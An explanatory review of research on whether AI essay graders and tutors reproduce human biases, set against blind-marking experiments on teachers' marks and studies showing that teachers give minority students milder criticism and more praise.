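# Whether AI Tutors and Graders Reproduce Human Biases in Scores and Feedback

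## What do AI graders and tutors do, and what would count as bias?

An AI grader is software that scores student work, usually with a written comment. An AI tutor is software that explains, questions and comments in conversation with a student. Most current versions of both run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes replies to written requests, called prompts. Teachers' marks and comments can depend on who they think the student is as well as on the work. The software's scores and comments might too, because LLMs learn from text that people wrote and some graders learn directly from marks that people gave.

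Many teachers now use AI, but only a minority mark with it. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), which covered 545 US school teachers in April and May 2026, 62% had used AI for their work, and 15% of those, or about one in eleven of all the teachers surveyed, had used it for grading or written feedback. In England, 7% of the teachers who answered the National Education Union's *State of education* survey in February 2026 marked with AI. Among secondary teachers, 10% did, up from 6% a year earlier. The US figure is somewhat higher in Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), where 16% of teachers graded with AI tools at least monthly.

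Wespieser's *From novelty to normal*, which draws on a large panel of English teachers in late 2025, reports that 46% of those who use AI use it for marking, far above other estimates. But the article omits marking from its summary of common uses and concludes that most use lies elsewhere, so about one in ten looks like a safer estimate. Wespieser also found that most teachers rely on general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot rather than products built for schools, so an "AI grader" is often a chatbot with an essay pasted into it.

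### From essay to score

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) used AI models to score 1,000 essays by US students in grades 6 to 10 (roughly ages 11 to 16). To grade one 610-word essay, their program built a prompt that told the model to act as an expert essay rater and use only the rubric provided, a written list of criteria for each score from 1 to 6. The rubric and the essay followed. The model had to reply in a fixed format with a whole number and a short rationale, and separate code extracted the number. The three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) with the best record in the study each gave the essay a 3, while the human score was 5.

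The model based that 3 only on the prompt and its training, without the student's earlier drafts or any information about what the class had covered. Other researchers include more in the prompt. The one in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) contains the assignment, the student's grade level and an instruction to give a confidence rating along with the score. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested 27 versions of a marking prompt on psychology coursework and exam answers from three UK universities. Two of their three models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human marks most closely when the prompt included no rubric.

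An AI tutor repeats this cycle at every turn. The software typically sends the model the conversation so far, so if a student mentions early on that the family speaks Spanish at home, that remark is still in the prompt when the model comments on the last paragraph.

Trained scoring models learn from essays that people have already marked, while a chatbot prompted by a teacher gets a rubric and perhaps a few examples. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces trained models to Project Essay Grade in 1966, which used word count, sentence length and punctuation to predict the score a human rater would give. Modern ones are language models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further, on thousands of marked essays. *Cyborg Data* (2025) describes scoring models that learn from up to 15,594. For a prompted chatbot, *Does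 the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) describes giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a high-scoring essay, a middling one and a weak one as examples.

This difference affects where bias could come from. A trained model learns to imitate the scores of particular raters, so if those raters marked some students down, the model can learn to do the same. A prompted chatbot's standard for a good essay comes mostly from its general training text, so it may also pick up any associations that text contains between groups of people and ability.

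### How identity reaches the grader

An identity cue is anything that signals who the student is. The most obvious cues are explicit, such as a name at the top of the page or a teacher's remark that the writer is an English learner. Sparks (2026) reports in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* that, in a Stanford study, such descriptions changed the comments LLMs wrote on identical essays.

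Even if a teacher types none of this, an AI tool connected to a school platform may automatically receive the platform's records of language status, disability and past grades. Lena Phalen, one of the Stanford researchers, told Sparks that researchers do not know what student information the tools get through these connections.

Bias is hardest to prevent when it comes through the writing itself, because dialect, phrasing and subject matter remain as implicit cues about the student after the name is deleted. Corsi and colleagues removed identifying details from every assignment before any model received it, which dealt with names and records but could not remove these cues.

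Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge from 5,592 school essays whether each writer was a native English speaker. It gave a definite answer for almost all of them and was right 82% of the time, averaged over six essay topics. Always guessing "native" would have been right more often, because nine in ten of the writers were native speakers. The better test is distance learning, the one topic where a quarter of the writers were non-native. There GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always guessing "native". When asked about gender, it declined to answer for about 92% of essays and was usually right about the rest. GPT-4o can therefore infer something about a writer's identity from the text, first-language background more than gender, but whether this affects the score is a separate question.

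### Two tests of bias

Score bias is a difference in marks caused by a student's identity, or by features the task is not meant to assess. Feedback bias is a difference in written comments (what they criticise, how much they praise, their tone) caused by a student's identity. Both definitions are causal, so a list of marks is not enough to show bias.

Researchers look for score bias in two main ways. In a counterfactual test, they give a grader the same work twice, changing only the identity cue, and compare the scores. In a benchmark comparison, they take essays that trained human raters have scored, subtract the human score from the AI score, and check whether the errors differ between groups of students.

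A grader can apply the same rule to every student and still be biased against one group. For example, it might take off a mark for mistakes with "a" and "the", although the rubric does not count them. English learners make these mistakes much more often than native speakers, so they would usually lose more marks.

| Essay | Writer | Human score | AI score | AI score with the writer's label swapped | AI error |
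|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Native speaker | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | Native speaker | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | English learner | 5 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| D | English learner | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The grader passes the counterfactual test because swapping the labels doesn't change its scores. It fails the benchmark comparison because English learners lose a full mark on every essay, while native speakers lose none.

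Suppose the developer patches the grader to add a mark whenever the label is "English learner". The errors disappear, but essay A would now get a 6 if someone relabelled its writer, so the patched grader fails the counterfactual test. For the grader to pass both tests, the developer has to stop it from penalising the articles.

A gap in average scores between groups is weaker evidence of bias than either test. Students differ in the teaching they have had and the time they have had to practise, so their essays may differ in quality. If an AI grader gives one group 3.5 on average and another 3.0, and human raters gave the same averages to the same essays, the software has reproduced the gap in human scores without widening it. *Content vs. Form* (2026) examines how much of the gap in writing scores between richer and poorer US students comes from what they write and how much from how they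 write it. Equal averages are also weak evidence of fairness, because one group may have written better essays and received the same average.

All of this treats the human score as correct, and it often isn't. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of UK psychology degrees in which the correlation between first and second markers ran from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units, where 1 would mean that both markers ranked the students identically, with the same relative spacing. Li and colleagues point out that when an LLM and a human disagree, the human may be wrong. Bias that the AI shares with human raters is a worse problem than noise in the raters' scores. If the raters behind the table had also taken a mark off English learners, the AI errors would all be zero and the AI would look fair in the benchmark comparison. A counterfactual test avoids this problem because it uses no human scores.

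### The PERSUADE corpus

A benchmark comparison needs a large set of essays with human scores and information about who wrote them. Few such sets are public, so many studies use the PERSUADE 2.0 corpus, which Crossley, Tian and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation*. It contains 25,996 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12 on 15 assignments. Some assignments ask students to argue from their own reasoning and others from source texts.

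Trained raters gave each essay a single score from 1 to 6, using the essay rubric from the SAT, a US college admissions test. They worked double-blind, and a third rater settled disagreements. The corpus also records the writers' gender, race, first-language background and disability status. For 20,759 essays, it records whether the student qualified for federal assistance, a rough sign of family income.

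Yang and colleagues could use only 6 of the 15 topics, because some lacked demographic data and others were missing their source texts. Only 26 of their essays on summer projects were by non-native speakers, too few to say much about that group on that topic. Raters who never see a name still read the prose, so they are exposed to implicit cues too.

### How closely AI scores match human ones

Most studies report agreement as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement expected if the same scores were paired at random. A two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. A value of 1 means the scores are identical, and 0 means agreement is no better than chance. A common minimum for using a scoring system in real tests is 0.70.

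Li and colleagues gathered 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025, most of them on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Agreement between AI and human scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, with many values below 0.70. Rangel and Davalos tested 18 open-weight models in 2026, and the best, GLM-5.2, reached 0.604. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, about the level at which human raters agree with each other on these essays (0.745). Those two results come from only 50 essays, however, and the plausible range for Fable ran from 0.588 to 0.853. Fine-tuned models do better on the same collection, at 0.78 to 0.80.

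Corsi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026. The best figures were 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model did best at all three, so a good result at one university is poor evidence of how a model will do at another. Mathematics is easier. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports 0.951 for GPT-5 on school mathematics, where the model gave the exact human score 83.9% of the time.

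Rangel and Davalos found that word count alone, scaled using 100 human-scored essays, reached a QWK of 0.688 with human scores, higher than every open-weight LLM tested without that calibration. Longer essays may really be better, or human raters may reward length for its own sake. Agreement figures can't show which explanation is right.

The pattern of errors is more relevant to fairness than the overall figure. The open-weight models bunched their scores in the middle of the scale. On average, they gave 4.00 to essays that humans had scored 6 and 2.15 to essays that humans had scored 1. Corsi and colleagues found the same bunching in all three of their models, and averaging the models together did not remove it. Suppose that students at one school wrote all the 6s in a batch and students at another wrote all the 1s. The grader would take about two marks off the average score at the stronger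 school and add about one at the weaker, even without any identity cue. Comparing only each group's average error would make this look like bias against the stronger school's students, so researchers also need to compare students whose essays earned the same human score.

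## What have blind-marking experiments found about human graders?

To tell whether an AI grader reproduces human biases, we need to know which biases human graders have and how large they are. Grade gaps between groups don't show this, so researchers study how marks change when graders know less about the student. Blind marking, in which the grader doesn't know whose work it is, gives them a baseline.

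Researchers test for bias in human marking in three ways. Some put random names on copies of the same script and check whether the marks vary with the name. Others compare two marks for the same students, one from a teacher who knows them and one from an examiner who doesn't. The rest check whether the gaps between groups change when a school or university switches from open to anonymous marking.

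Researchers usually report the results of blind-marking experiments in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of scores, so that readers can compare exams with different scales. On an exam with an SD of 20 marks, 0.05 SD is one mark.

### Random names on identical scripts

In April 2007, 69 children aged 7 to 14 in an Indian city sat an exam in maths, Hindi and art, competing for a prize worth more than half their parents' monthly income. Hanna and Linden (2012), in *Discrimination in Grading*, removed the children's details from the papers, photocopied them and gave each copy a new cover sheet with a randomly drawn name, caste, gender and age. Each of 120 local teachers then marked 25 copies, 3,000 in all. The teachers also had to write the details from each cover sheet onto a roster, which made the details hard to overlook.

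This is the counterfactual test with human graders. The experiment put low-caste names on randomly chosen scripts, so those scripts were as good on average as the others, and any systematic difference in marks must come from the cover sheet.

Teachers scored scripts with lower-caste names 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) lower than scripts with high-caste names, depending on what the estimate controls for. This is at most 1.5 percentage points on the exam. Children who were actually from lower castes scored 0.41 SD below high-caste children, so a bias of this size would account for at most about a fifth of the real gap. The gender and age on the cover sheet made no difference. The caste penalty was no larger in art, the most subjective part of the exam, than in maths, where teachers had an answer key but decided how much partial credit to give.

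The penalty for low-caste children was about 0.22 SD on the first script marked and had almost disappeared by the twenty-fifth. Hanna and Linden interpret this as statistical discrimination, in which a grader who is unsure about an individual falls back on beliefs about the group. A grader who simply disliked low-caste children would presumably have kept marking them down, and a tired one would have penalised them more towards the end. The penalty came from lower-caste teachers, while upper-caste teachers gave the two sets of scripts nearly the same marks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that graders favour their own group.

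In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Chowdhury, Klauzner and Slonim used the design at an Australian university without telling the markers about the experiment. The markers thought they were marking replacement or external exams. Fourteen of them graded 101 real scripts in economics, business and IT. Markers in the same subject got the same scripts, but the names on them varied: White, Chinese, or a White first name with a Chinese surname.

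On average, scripts with Chinese names got 1.14 marks out of 100 more than scripts with White names, or 0.06 SD, a gap that chance would produce about one time in ten. Most of it came from business, the only one of the three subjects where Chinese students do better than White students in the university's records. This also fits statistical discrimination, though here the group's reputation would have raised its marks. Scripts with male and female names got the same marks.

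The paper's main claim is that, among copies marked close to a grade boundary (50, 65, 75 or 85 at this university), those with Chinese names were 26 percentage points less likely to land just above it than those with White names. If markers round up a 49 more readily for some names than for others, the harm is real, because a student who fails has to repeat the course. The finding is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since the estimate rests on 109 marked copies from economics and IT. Chowdhury and colleagues left out business because its markers saw only part of the exam and could not have known a student's total. With business included, the gap falls to about 8 points.

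If scripts with White names get higher marks than scripts with Chinese names, markers may be raising one group's marks or lowering the other's. To separate these two effects, Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh (2016), in *Endophilia or Exophobia*, compared scripts with names to scripts without them. During the June 2012 exams at Maastricht University's School of Business and Economics, invigilators put yellow sheets with instructions to write only an ID number on the desks in the first three rows of each block. Forty-two graders marked the 1,495 exams.

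Graders scored students of their own nationality 0.165 SD higher when they could see the name, enough to lift a student from the middle of the class to the 57th percentile. Seeing the name did not lower the scores of students of other nationalities. Gender had no significant effect. Most of the graders and students were Dutch or German. Dutch students had a reputation for working less hard and did get lower grades, but Dutch graders favoured them at least as much as German graders favoured German students, so beliefs about ability can't easily explain this favouritism.

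All of this assumes that graders treat a nameless script neutrally. Graders irritated by students who seemed to have forgotten to write their names might have marked those scripts down, making the named ones look favoured. Four of the 33 graders who answered a survey said they had felt annoyed. When Feld and colleagues excluded those four, the estimate of favouritism grew.

Other experiments with names have had mixed results. In the Netherlands, van Ewijk (2011) found that teachers gave the same essays the same grades under Dutch names as under Turkish or Moroccan ones. Bischoff, Ejrnæs and Rubin describe a Swedish experiment in which 113 teachers assessed one assignment with either "Mohammed" or "Carl" inserted in the text. It also found no significant difference. In Sprietsma's German experiment (2013), however, primary school teachers scored essays with Turkish names 0.10 SD lower.

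The most recent null result on grades comes from France. *Can Racial Bias in Teachers' Decisions Be Reduced?* reports preliminary findings from a 2025 experiment in which 631 teachers each graded an essay by a fictitious student and recommended an academic track. The student's name suggested either North African or French origin. Teachers gave both groups the same grades, but they discriminated against students with North African names when recommending a track and judging potential, which an experiment on grading alone would have missed. One explanation is that teachers can base a grade on the essay itself but have to guess at a student's potential, which leaves more room for beliefs about groups.

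Zanga and De Gioannis (2023) point out in *Discrimination in grading*, a review of 37 school studies, that a null result in this design could mean either that the graders are fair or that they did not notice the name. To make the names harder to miss, Van Ewijk, and later Quinn in the United States, put them in the text of the essays. Even when graders notice a name, they learn much less about a student from it than they would from a year of teaching, so these experiments are closer to external examining than to marking one's own class.

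### Weak work and busy markers

Two British experiments tested when bias is most likely to appear. In one, 397 teachers read a record for an 11-year-old boy, then graded a piece of writing they believed to be his. Details in the record, such as his parents' jobs and whether he received free school meals, indicated that he was White British or Black Caribbean, and well-off or poor. Half the teachers saw writing above the expected standard for his age and half saw writing below it.

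With the stronger piece, neither class nor ethnicity affected the grade. With the weaker piece, teachers gave the well-off White boy about 0.8 points out of 10 more than either of the poor boys, apparently giving him the benefit of the doubt. Across both pieces, they counted about one more error in the same text when they thought the writer was poor.

In the other experiment, 334 undergraduates judged one piece of work, some of them while doing a demanding listening task. Those doing the demanding task gave a boost to the well-off White student but not to the poor or Black Caribbean students. The result matters if it carries over to teachers, who mark in the evenings with other things on their minds. But none of the participants was a working teacher, and a listening task only roughly imitates the demands of a teacher's week.

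### Two marks for the same student

An Israeli student's matriculation score in a subject is the average of two marks, one from the student's own teacher and one from an outside agency that doesn't know who the student is. Lavy (2008) compared the gap between boys and girls in the two marks, which should be about the same if teachers are neutral. Boys did worse relative to girls in their teachers' marking than in the agency's, by as much as 0.272 SD.

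The strength of this design is that it uses real classroom marks, often many thousands of them. Its weakness is that the two marks come from different exams, although in Israel both exams drew on the same bank of questions. Boys may do relatively better when the stakes are high. Teachers may also reward good behaviour, which would help girls even if no teacher was thinking about gender.

Andersland (2017), in *The Extent of Bias in Grading*, turned this objection into a small model. Simplified, it says that:

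*teacher's mark − blind mark = bias + the student's advantage on that kind of test + differences in the skills tested + chance*

Only the first term on the right represents unfair marking. When two graders mark the same script, the second term is zero, and the third reflects only a difference in what each grader rewards.

Andersland used a small sample from Bergen, Norway, where in 2015 teachers marked their own students' end-of-year tests and colleagues at the same school marked the same tests without names. The teachers' marks were 0.17 SD higher than their colleagues'. At the same schools, the gap between teachers' course grades and the external national exam was 0.42 SD. The difference between the two gaps may be due to stricter outside examiners or to students doing better on classroom tests. A researcher with only the 0.42 SD figure could not have said how much of it was favouritism.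 With only 99 students, the Bergen sample was too small for firm conclusions about differences between boys and girls.

Even when a teacher and a blind marker grade the same scripts, a difference between their marks may not show bias. A teacher who bunches marks in the middle of the scale, as AI graders do, will seem to penalise a strong group and favour a weak one even if they treat everyone alike.

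Finland's school-leaving exam allows a much larger comparison on identical answers. The student's teacher marks the answers first, with the name visible. An external examiner then marks the same answers without the name, and only the second mark counts. *The extent and consequences of teacher biases against immigrants* (Sahlström and Silliman, 2024) covers about 550,000 exams by 110,486 students. Relative to the blind examiners, teachers gave students from immigrant families 0.06 SD less than they gave natives. The corresponding difference between girls and boys was 0.005 SD.

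Bunching is unlikely to explain the gap, because teachers' and examiners' scores for native students matched almost exactly across the whole range. The gap was close to zero in maths and widest in foreign languages, where teachers have more discretion. It fell to 0.02 SD among students with the same teacher, so much of the overall gap comes from which subjects immigrants take and who teaches them. The examiners could also see the teacher's mark. If this pulled their marks closer to the teacher's, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

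Nearly all of the Finnish gap came from the best students. The gap was about 0.34 SD at the top final grade, and there was none in the bottom half of the grades. In the British study of the 11-year-old's writing, by contrast, bias appeared only on weak work. Sahlström and Silliman suggest that a teacher who has mostly met struggling immigrant students may find it hard to recognise an excellent one. Both patterns are compatible with graders relying on stereotypes, but together they don't establish whether bias is generally greater on strong or weak work.

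Among earlier students at the same schools, immigrants at a school in the most biased quarter were roughly 16% less likely to go on to higher education than those at a school with a middling level of bias, after allowing for earlier grades and family background. The teacher's mark doesn't affect university admission, so it can't be the direct cause. Teachers who undervalue a student's exam may also expect less of the student or offer less encouragement. But the more biased schools were mostly small and rural, and something else about them may hold immigrants back.

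The newest large study finds the opposite bias, in favour of students from immigrant families. *Discrimination in Grading?* (Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme, 2026) compared the report grades of students in Germany with their scores on anonymous standardised tests, for 92,937 students in German and 81,022 in maths. Students born abroad or with a parent born abroad scored 0.62 SD below the rest on the German test and 0.46 SD below on the maths test. In their teachers' grades, the gap was 0.26 SD smaller in German and 0.20 SD smaller in maths.

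About half of that narrowing happens because minority students are more often in classes or schools with lenient grading. The rest looks like teachers making allowances. It was larger among German teachers who said they demanded much less from weaker students (0.32 SD, against 0.18 for the others), and non-minority students whose parents had little education got a similar boost. But Andersland's objection applies fully here, because report grades in Germany count oral participation as well as written exams, while the standardised German test covered only listening and reading. If the two groups differ less in classroom participation than in reading, the gap in grades will be smaller even if teachers make no allowances.

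Bredtmann and colleagues also explain why many earlier studies may have found discrimination that was not there. Those studies compared the grades of minority and majority students who had the same test score, but a test score is partly luck. If minority students score lower on average, a minority student with a high score is more likely to have been lucky than a majority student with the same score. A fair teacher who knows what each can usually do will give the minority student a slightly lower grade, which will look like discrimination in the data. Zhu (2026) corrected for this in US data and found that teachers rated Black students higher than White students with the same test performance. Comparing AI scores for groups of students matched on a single noisy human score has the same problem.

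### When an institution switches to anonymous marking

In 2019 Roskilde University in Denmark replaced names with numbers on the exam for a compulsory statistics course. The examiners had no part in the decision and were not warned. Bischoff and colleagues compared the 428 exams from 2018, when every page carried the student's name, with 470 from 2019. If examiners had been marking minority students down because of their names, the grade gap with majority students should have shrunk in 2019.

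The gap between students with majority and minority names grew slightly when examiners could no longer see the names. On a scale from −3 to 12, students with majority names were 2.70 points ahead in 2018, when names were visible, and 3.17 points ahead in 2019, when they were hidden. This could mean that examiners who saw the names had been a little generous to minority students, but the change was not statistically significant. Neither was the change in the gap between men and women.

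The main strength of the Roskilde study is that nothing was staged, so the examiners had no reason to be on their best behaviour. The comparison assumes that the two years' students were alike, and the nearly identical school grades of the two intakes support this. The small number of exams with minority names is a bigger problem, with only 61 in 2018 and 73 in 2019. Because grades varied so widely, chance could move the comparison by roughly a point and a half in either direction, or more than a third of an SD. The study could not have detected a penalty like the one in India. Its result is therefore good evidence against a large bias but almost no evidence about a small one.

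The Australian university in the names experiment also introduced anonymous marking in 2018, and Chowdhury and colleagues checked its records for an effect. They could not separate the effect of anonymity from an existing trend, because marks had been falling since 2014, at a different rate for each group of students.

### The pooled evidence

Together, the experiments suggest a larger bias than any of the name studies described so far. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 23 analyses from 20 experiments, with 1,935 graders in all. Every experiment gave graders some information about the student besides the work itself. The pooled effect was g = 0.36, where g is the difference between two averages in SDs, so the irrelevant information shifted marks by about a third of an SD.

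Malouff and Thorsteinsson's estimate combines the effects of several kinds of irrelevant information, including ethnicity, learning difficulties, an unattractive appearance and poor earlier work. They found no type with a significantly larger effect than the others, but with 23 analyses split among several types, they could have detected only a very large difference. The small penalties for names in India and Germany, and the null results in France and the Netherlands, are a better guide to the effect of ethnicity alone.

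Zanga and De Gioannis counted how many studies found bias instead of averaging their results. Of the 21 studies that looked at gender, 52% found bias, generally in favour of girls. Of the 15 on race or ethnicity, 40% found bias, 33% did not, and the rest found it only in certain conditions. In all but one of the studies that found racial or ethnic bias, it favoured White or majority students.

Whether a study found bias depended more on its method than on its topic. Of the studies that statistically compared teachers' grades with blind test scores, 79% found bias, compared with 31% of experiments. Some of that gap must come from the problems that Andersland and Bredtmann and colleagues describe, which can make fair teachers look biased. Some may come from experiments that were too small to detect bias, or whose graders never noticed the student's name. These percentages also count small and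 large biases equally, and Zanga and De Gioannis warn that journals may have rejected studies that found no bias.

### Which human biases could an AI grader reproduce?

The best-documented and most general human bias is that graders let facts unrelated to the work, such as a record of poor past performance, affect the mark. An AI tool that receives past grades through a school platform has this kind of information, so it could show the same bias or avoid it.

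Human graders' bias by ethnicity and caste is smaller and varies by setting. Experiments that randomly assigned names to scripts found penalties for minority names of between zero and 0.10 SD, and in Australian business exams minority names received a bonus. An AI grader that took a third of an SD off every script with a minority name would penalize those students much more heavily than these human graders did. To reproduce the human pattern, its bias would have to vary with the reputation of each group in each subject.

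Teachers' own marks often favour girls more than blind marks do, but swapping male and female names made no difference in experiments in India or Australia. This suggests that much of the girls' advantage comes from what teachers see in class or from the kind of test, and a grader that sees only an essay can't draw on either. Fewer studies have examined social class, but the experiments and the few school studies in Zanga and De Gioannis's review agree that poorer students get lower marks for the same work. This makes class bias a better candidate for AI graders to reproduce than its small share of the research would suggest.

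Software has no nationality, so the closest it could come to favouring its own is to favour the people whose writing or marks it learned from. The bias at grade boundaries needs a larger study before anyone looks for an AI version. The order effect in India is a more promising lead. Teachers there relied on caste most at the start of the pile, before they had a sense of the range of scripts, and a chatbot that scores each essay in a fresh conversation marks every script without having seen the others.

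## How do teachers' written comments differ by student identity?

Most experiments on marks found small penalties for minority students, or none. In experiments on written comments, by contrast, evaluators tend to criticise minority students less, and often praise them more, for the same work. Milder criticism can still disadvantage these students, because they need to know what is wrong with their work to improve it.

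Teachers have much more freedom over a comment than over a mark. Two teachers could both give an essay with ten faults the 3 out of 6 it deserves, while one points out seven of the faults and the other points out three. Both sets of comments would be accurate, but the student would learn much less from the second.

Praise can help students, but it does harm when it replaces advice. Park et al. (2024), in *Positive feedback as a lever to boost students' STEM outcomes*, found that positive comments on calculus exams raised students' sense of belonging and confidence, most among students from under-represented groups. Good (2024), in *Gates AI Equity Initiative Literature Review*, describes a 1987 experiment by Butler in which 200 children received individual comments, grades, standard praise or no feedback on their work. The children who received comments later showed the most interest and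 performed best, while praise affected motivation in much the same way as grades.

### More praise for weak essays

Harber (1998), in *Feedback to minorities*, asked White undergraduates to comment on an essay that they thought a Black or a White fellow student had written. They were less critical when they thought the writer was Black, but only in comments on the essay's content, not on mechanics such as grammar. Judging an argument is more subjective than spotting a misspelt word, so an evaluator who wants to be lenient has more room to do so when commenting on content. Harber's result is an example of positive feedback bias, in which evaluators give minority students more praise and milder criticism than other students for the same work.

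In *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias* (2012), Harber and his colleagues repeated the test with working teachers. According to Live Science's *'Positive Bias' May Be Hurting Minority Students*, the 113 teachers were all White and came from two public school districts near New York, one middle-class and White, the other working-class and racially mixed. Each teacher commented on a deliberately poor essay that they believed a Black, Latino or White student had written.

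Teachers gave more praise and less criticism when they thought the writer was Latino. When they thought the writer was Black, they did so only if they had little support from fellow teachers and school administrators. The finding about support needs to be tested in a larger study, because it depends on differences among the teachers who thought the writer was Black, probably fewer than 40 people.

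The tone of a comment can also conflict with the praise in it. In *The conflicted language of interracial feedback* (2019), Reeves, Pennebaker and colleagues had White undergraduates write long, open-ended comments on a poor essay through a website. Those who thought the writer was Black gave more open praise and more encouragement to pursue a career that involves writing, but the style of their comments subtly diminished the writer. Counting compliments would have missed part of this difference.

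### Less criticism, same score

Harber's early experiments combined praise and criticism into a single measure, so they could not show whether evaluators were adding compliments or leaving out criticism. *The Feedback Withholding Bias* (Croft, 2011), a master's thesis at the University of British Columbia, separated the two. Students there read essays they thought were by local high-school pupils, each with a profile sheet giving the author's ethnicity. They highlighted passages that needed work in blue and well-written ones in yellow, and Croft measured the highlighting in centimetres. The students then scored each essay out of 100. They expected to pass their comments on to the authors by video call and email.

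In the first experiment, 52 White students highlighted and scored work by Aboriginal and White authors about the same on average. In the second, 62 White and Asian students highlighted 35.0 cm of text as needing work when the author was Black and 46.5 cm when the author was White, about a quarter less for the Black author. Neither the amount of praise nor the scores differed significantly, so comparing scores alone would have missed the difference in criticism.

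Croft uses the term feedback withholding bias for evaluators leaving out useful criticism for fear of seeming prejudiced. The evidence for this fear comes from a questionnaire that distinguished avoiding prejudice because equality matters to you personally from avoiding it because you worry about disapproval. In both experiments, people who worried about disapproval but cared little about equality held back more criticism from the minority author than people with neither motive. They also gave that author relatively higher scores. Croft and Schmader (2012) published both experiments in the journal article *The feedback withholding bias*.

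The overall gap appeared in only one of the two experiments, and all the evaluators were undergraduates. Samples of 52 and 62 are small for a finding that depends on a combination of two motives, though the same combination mattered both times. Highlighting measures how much text an evaluator criticised but not how harshly.

### Fear of seeming prejudiced, or low expectations?

*The model of threat-infused intergroup feedback*, Harber's 2023 review, attributes the bias mainly to racial anxiety, many White people's worry that they will reveal prejudice to others or to themselves. Inflated praise eases this worry. Croft describes an earlier experiment by Harber's group in which White trainee teachers showed more of the bias after a survey with loaded questions threatened their image of themselves as fair-minded. The review argues that the resulting comments reduce minority students' trust in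 feedback, lower their self-esteem and may undermine their learning.

Croft puts more weight on evaluators' concern with how others see them than on their concern with how they see themselves. She also tested a more generous motive, the wish to protect disadvantaged students from discouragement, but it did not predict who held back criticism.

The theory of shifting standards offers a competing explanation that does not involve fear. If a teacher expects less of a group, a mediocre essay by one of its members may seem good "for them". In maths, Good describes a similar pattern, in which high-achieving girls may receive effusive praise, as if their success were an anomaly, while low-achieving girls receive milder feedback than low-achieving boys.

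Lower expectations would explain extra praise and higher ratings for minority students. They explain Croft's second experiment less well, because ratings and scores were equal and only criticism differed. Fear of seeming prejudiced also explains why teachers are lenient about content but not grammar, since a grammar correction is hard to mistake for prejudice. But evaluators who expect less could also overlook faults, so neither experiment rules out low expectations.

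### Comfort that lowers expectations

Some kind comments discourage students by implying that they lack ability. In *It's ok — Not everyone can be good at math* (Rattan, Good and Dweck, 2012), 95 undergraduates read an article saying either that mathematical ability is fixed or that it can be developed, then imagined teaching a 12-year-old who had scored 65% on a test. Those who read that ability is fixed attributed 42% of the result to a lack of mathematical intelligence, compared with 26% in the other group. They were also more inclined to console the pupil by explaining that some people just aren't "math people", and to set less homework.

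The researchers found the same link among 41 doctoral students in maths-related subjects, nearly all of whom had taught. The more strongly the doctoral students believed that ability is fixed, the more willing they were to console a failing student for lacking ability or to discuss dropping the course.

To find out what students infer from such comments, the researchers asked 54 undergraduates to imagine getting 65% on a calculus test and then hearing from the professor. In every version, the professor called them talented in general and said he or she cared. In one version, the professor said nothing more. In the comforting version, the professor added that not everyone is a "math person" and promised easier tasks and fewer questions in class. In the strategy version, the professor suggested a tutor and new study methods, and promised harder tasks and more questions.

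Students who read the comforting version thought the professor saw their ability as fixed and expected little of them. They rated their motivation at 3.3 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for the strategy version and 4.5 for the version with only the caring words. They expected an average final grade of about 71%, while the other two groups expected about 80%. The caring words alone had a much smaller effect, so the harm came mostly from the message about ability.

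Bonilla (2025), in *Replication of Study 4 by Rattan, Good & Dweck*, repeated the experiment with 54 Stanford undergraduates and found the same pattern. Motivation was 3.0 after the comforting version and above 5 after the other two. Both experiments measured reactions to an imagined professor, not learning. The comforting version included both "not a math person" and an offer of easier work, so it is unclear which did more harm.

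These findings don't show bias by identity. Evaluators responded the same way when the researchers changed the pupil's name from Jennifer to Jason. Comforting comments are biased only if teachers give them more often to some groups than to others for the same work.

### Recent experiments in mathematics

In *Same Idea, Shifting Standards* (2026; working paper 2024), Garcia Coppersmith, Kleen and colleagues showed 312 US teachers six short cartoon lessons. In one, a child works out 12 × 5 by adding 10 × 5 and 2 × 5. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to a version in which the children were mostly Black, mostly Latino or mostly White. The lessons were otherwise identical. Teachers said aloud what they would tell the class next, and trained raters scored the praise from 0 (none) to 2 (specific praise for what the child had done).

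Teachers judged the child's thinking equally good whether the class on screen was Black, Latino or White. They gave about 0.2 SD more praise in the Black classroom than in the White one, but this difference was only marginally significant once the analysis allowed for differences between teachers and their areas. They gave no extra praise in the Latino classroom. Teachers also rated the same problems as slightly harder when the class was Black (by 0.11 points on a five-point scale) or Latino (by 0.14 points). The class should have made no difference to these ratings, because the question was about the typical American fourth grader.

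Shifting standards would predict extra praise alongside lower expectations, and the extra praise for Black students fits Harber's results. The lack of extra praise for Latino students does not, because in Harber's 2012 experiment the bias towards Latino students was more consistent than the bias towards Black students. The results also give some reason to doubt that teachers praise students instead of challenging them. The highest praise scores went to specific remarks, which tell a child what worked, and teachers were, if anything, more likely to ask the Black class to discuss and explain the idea.

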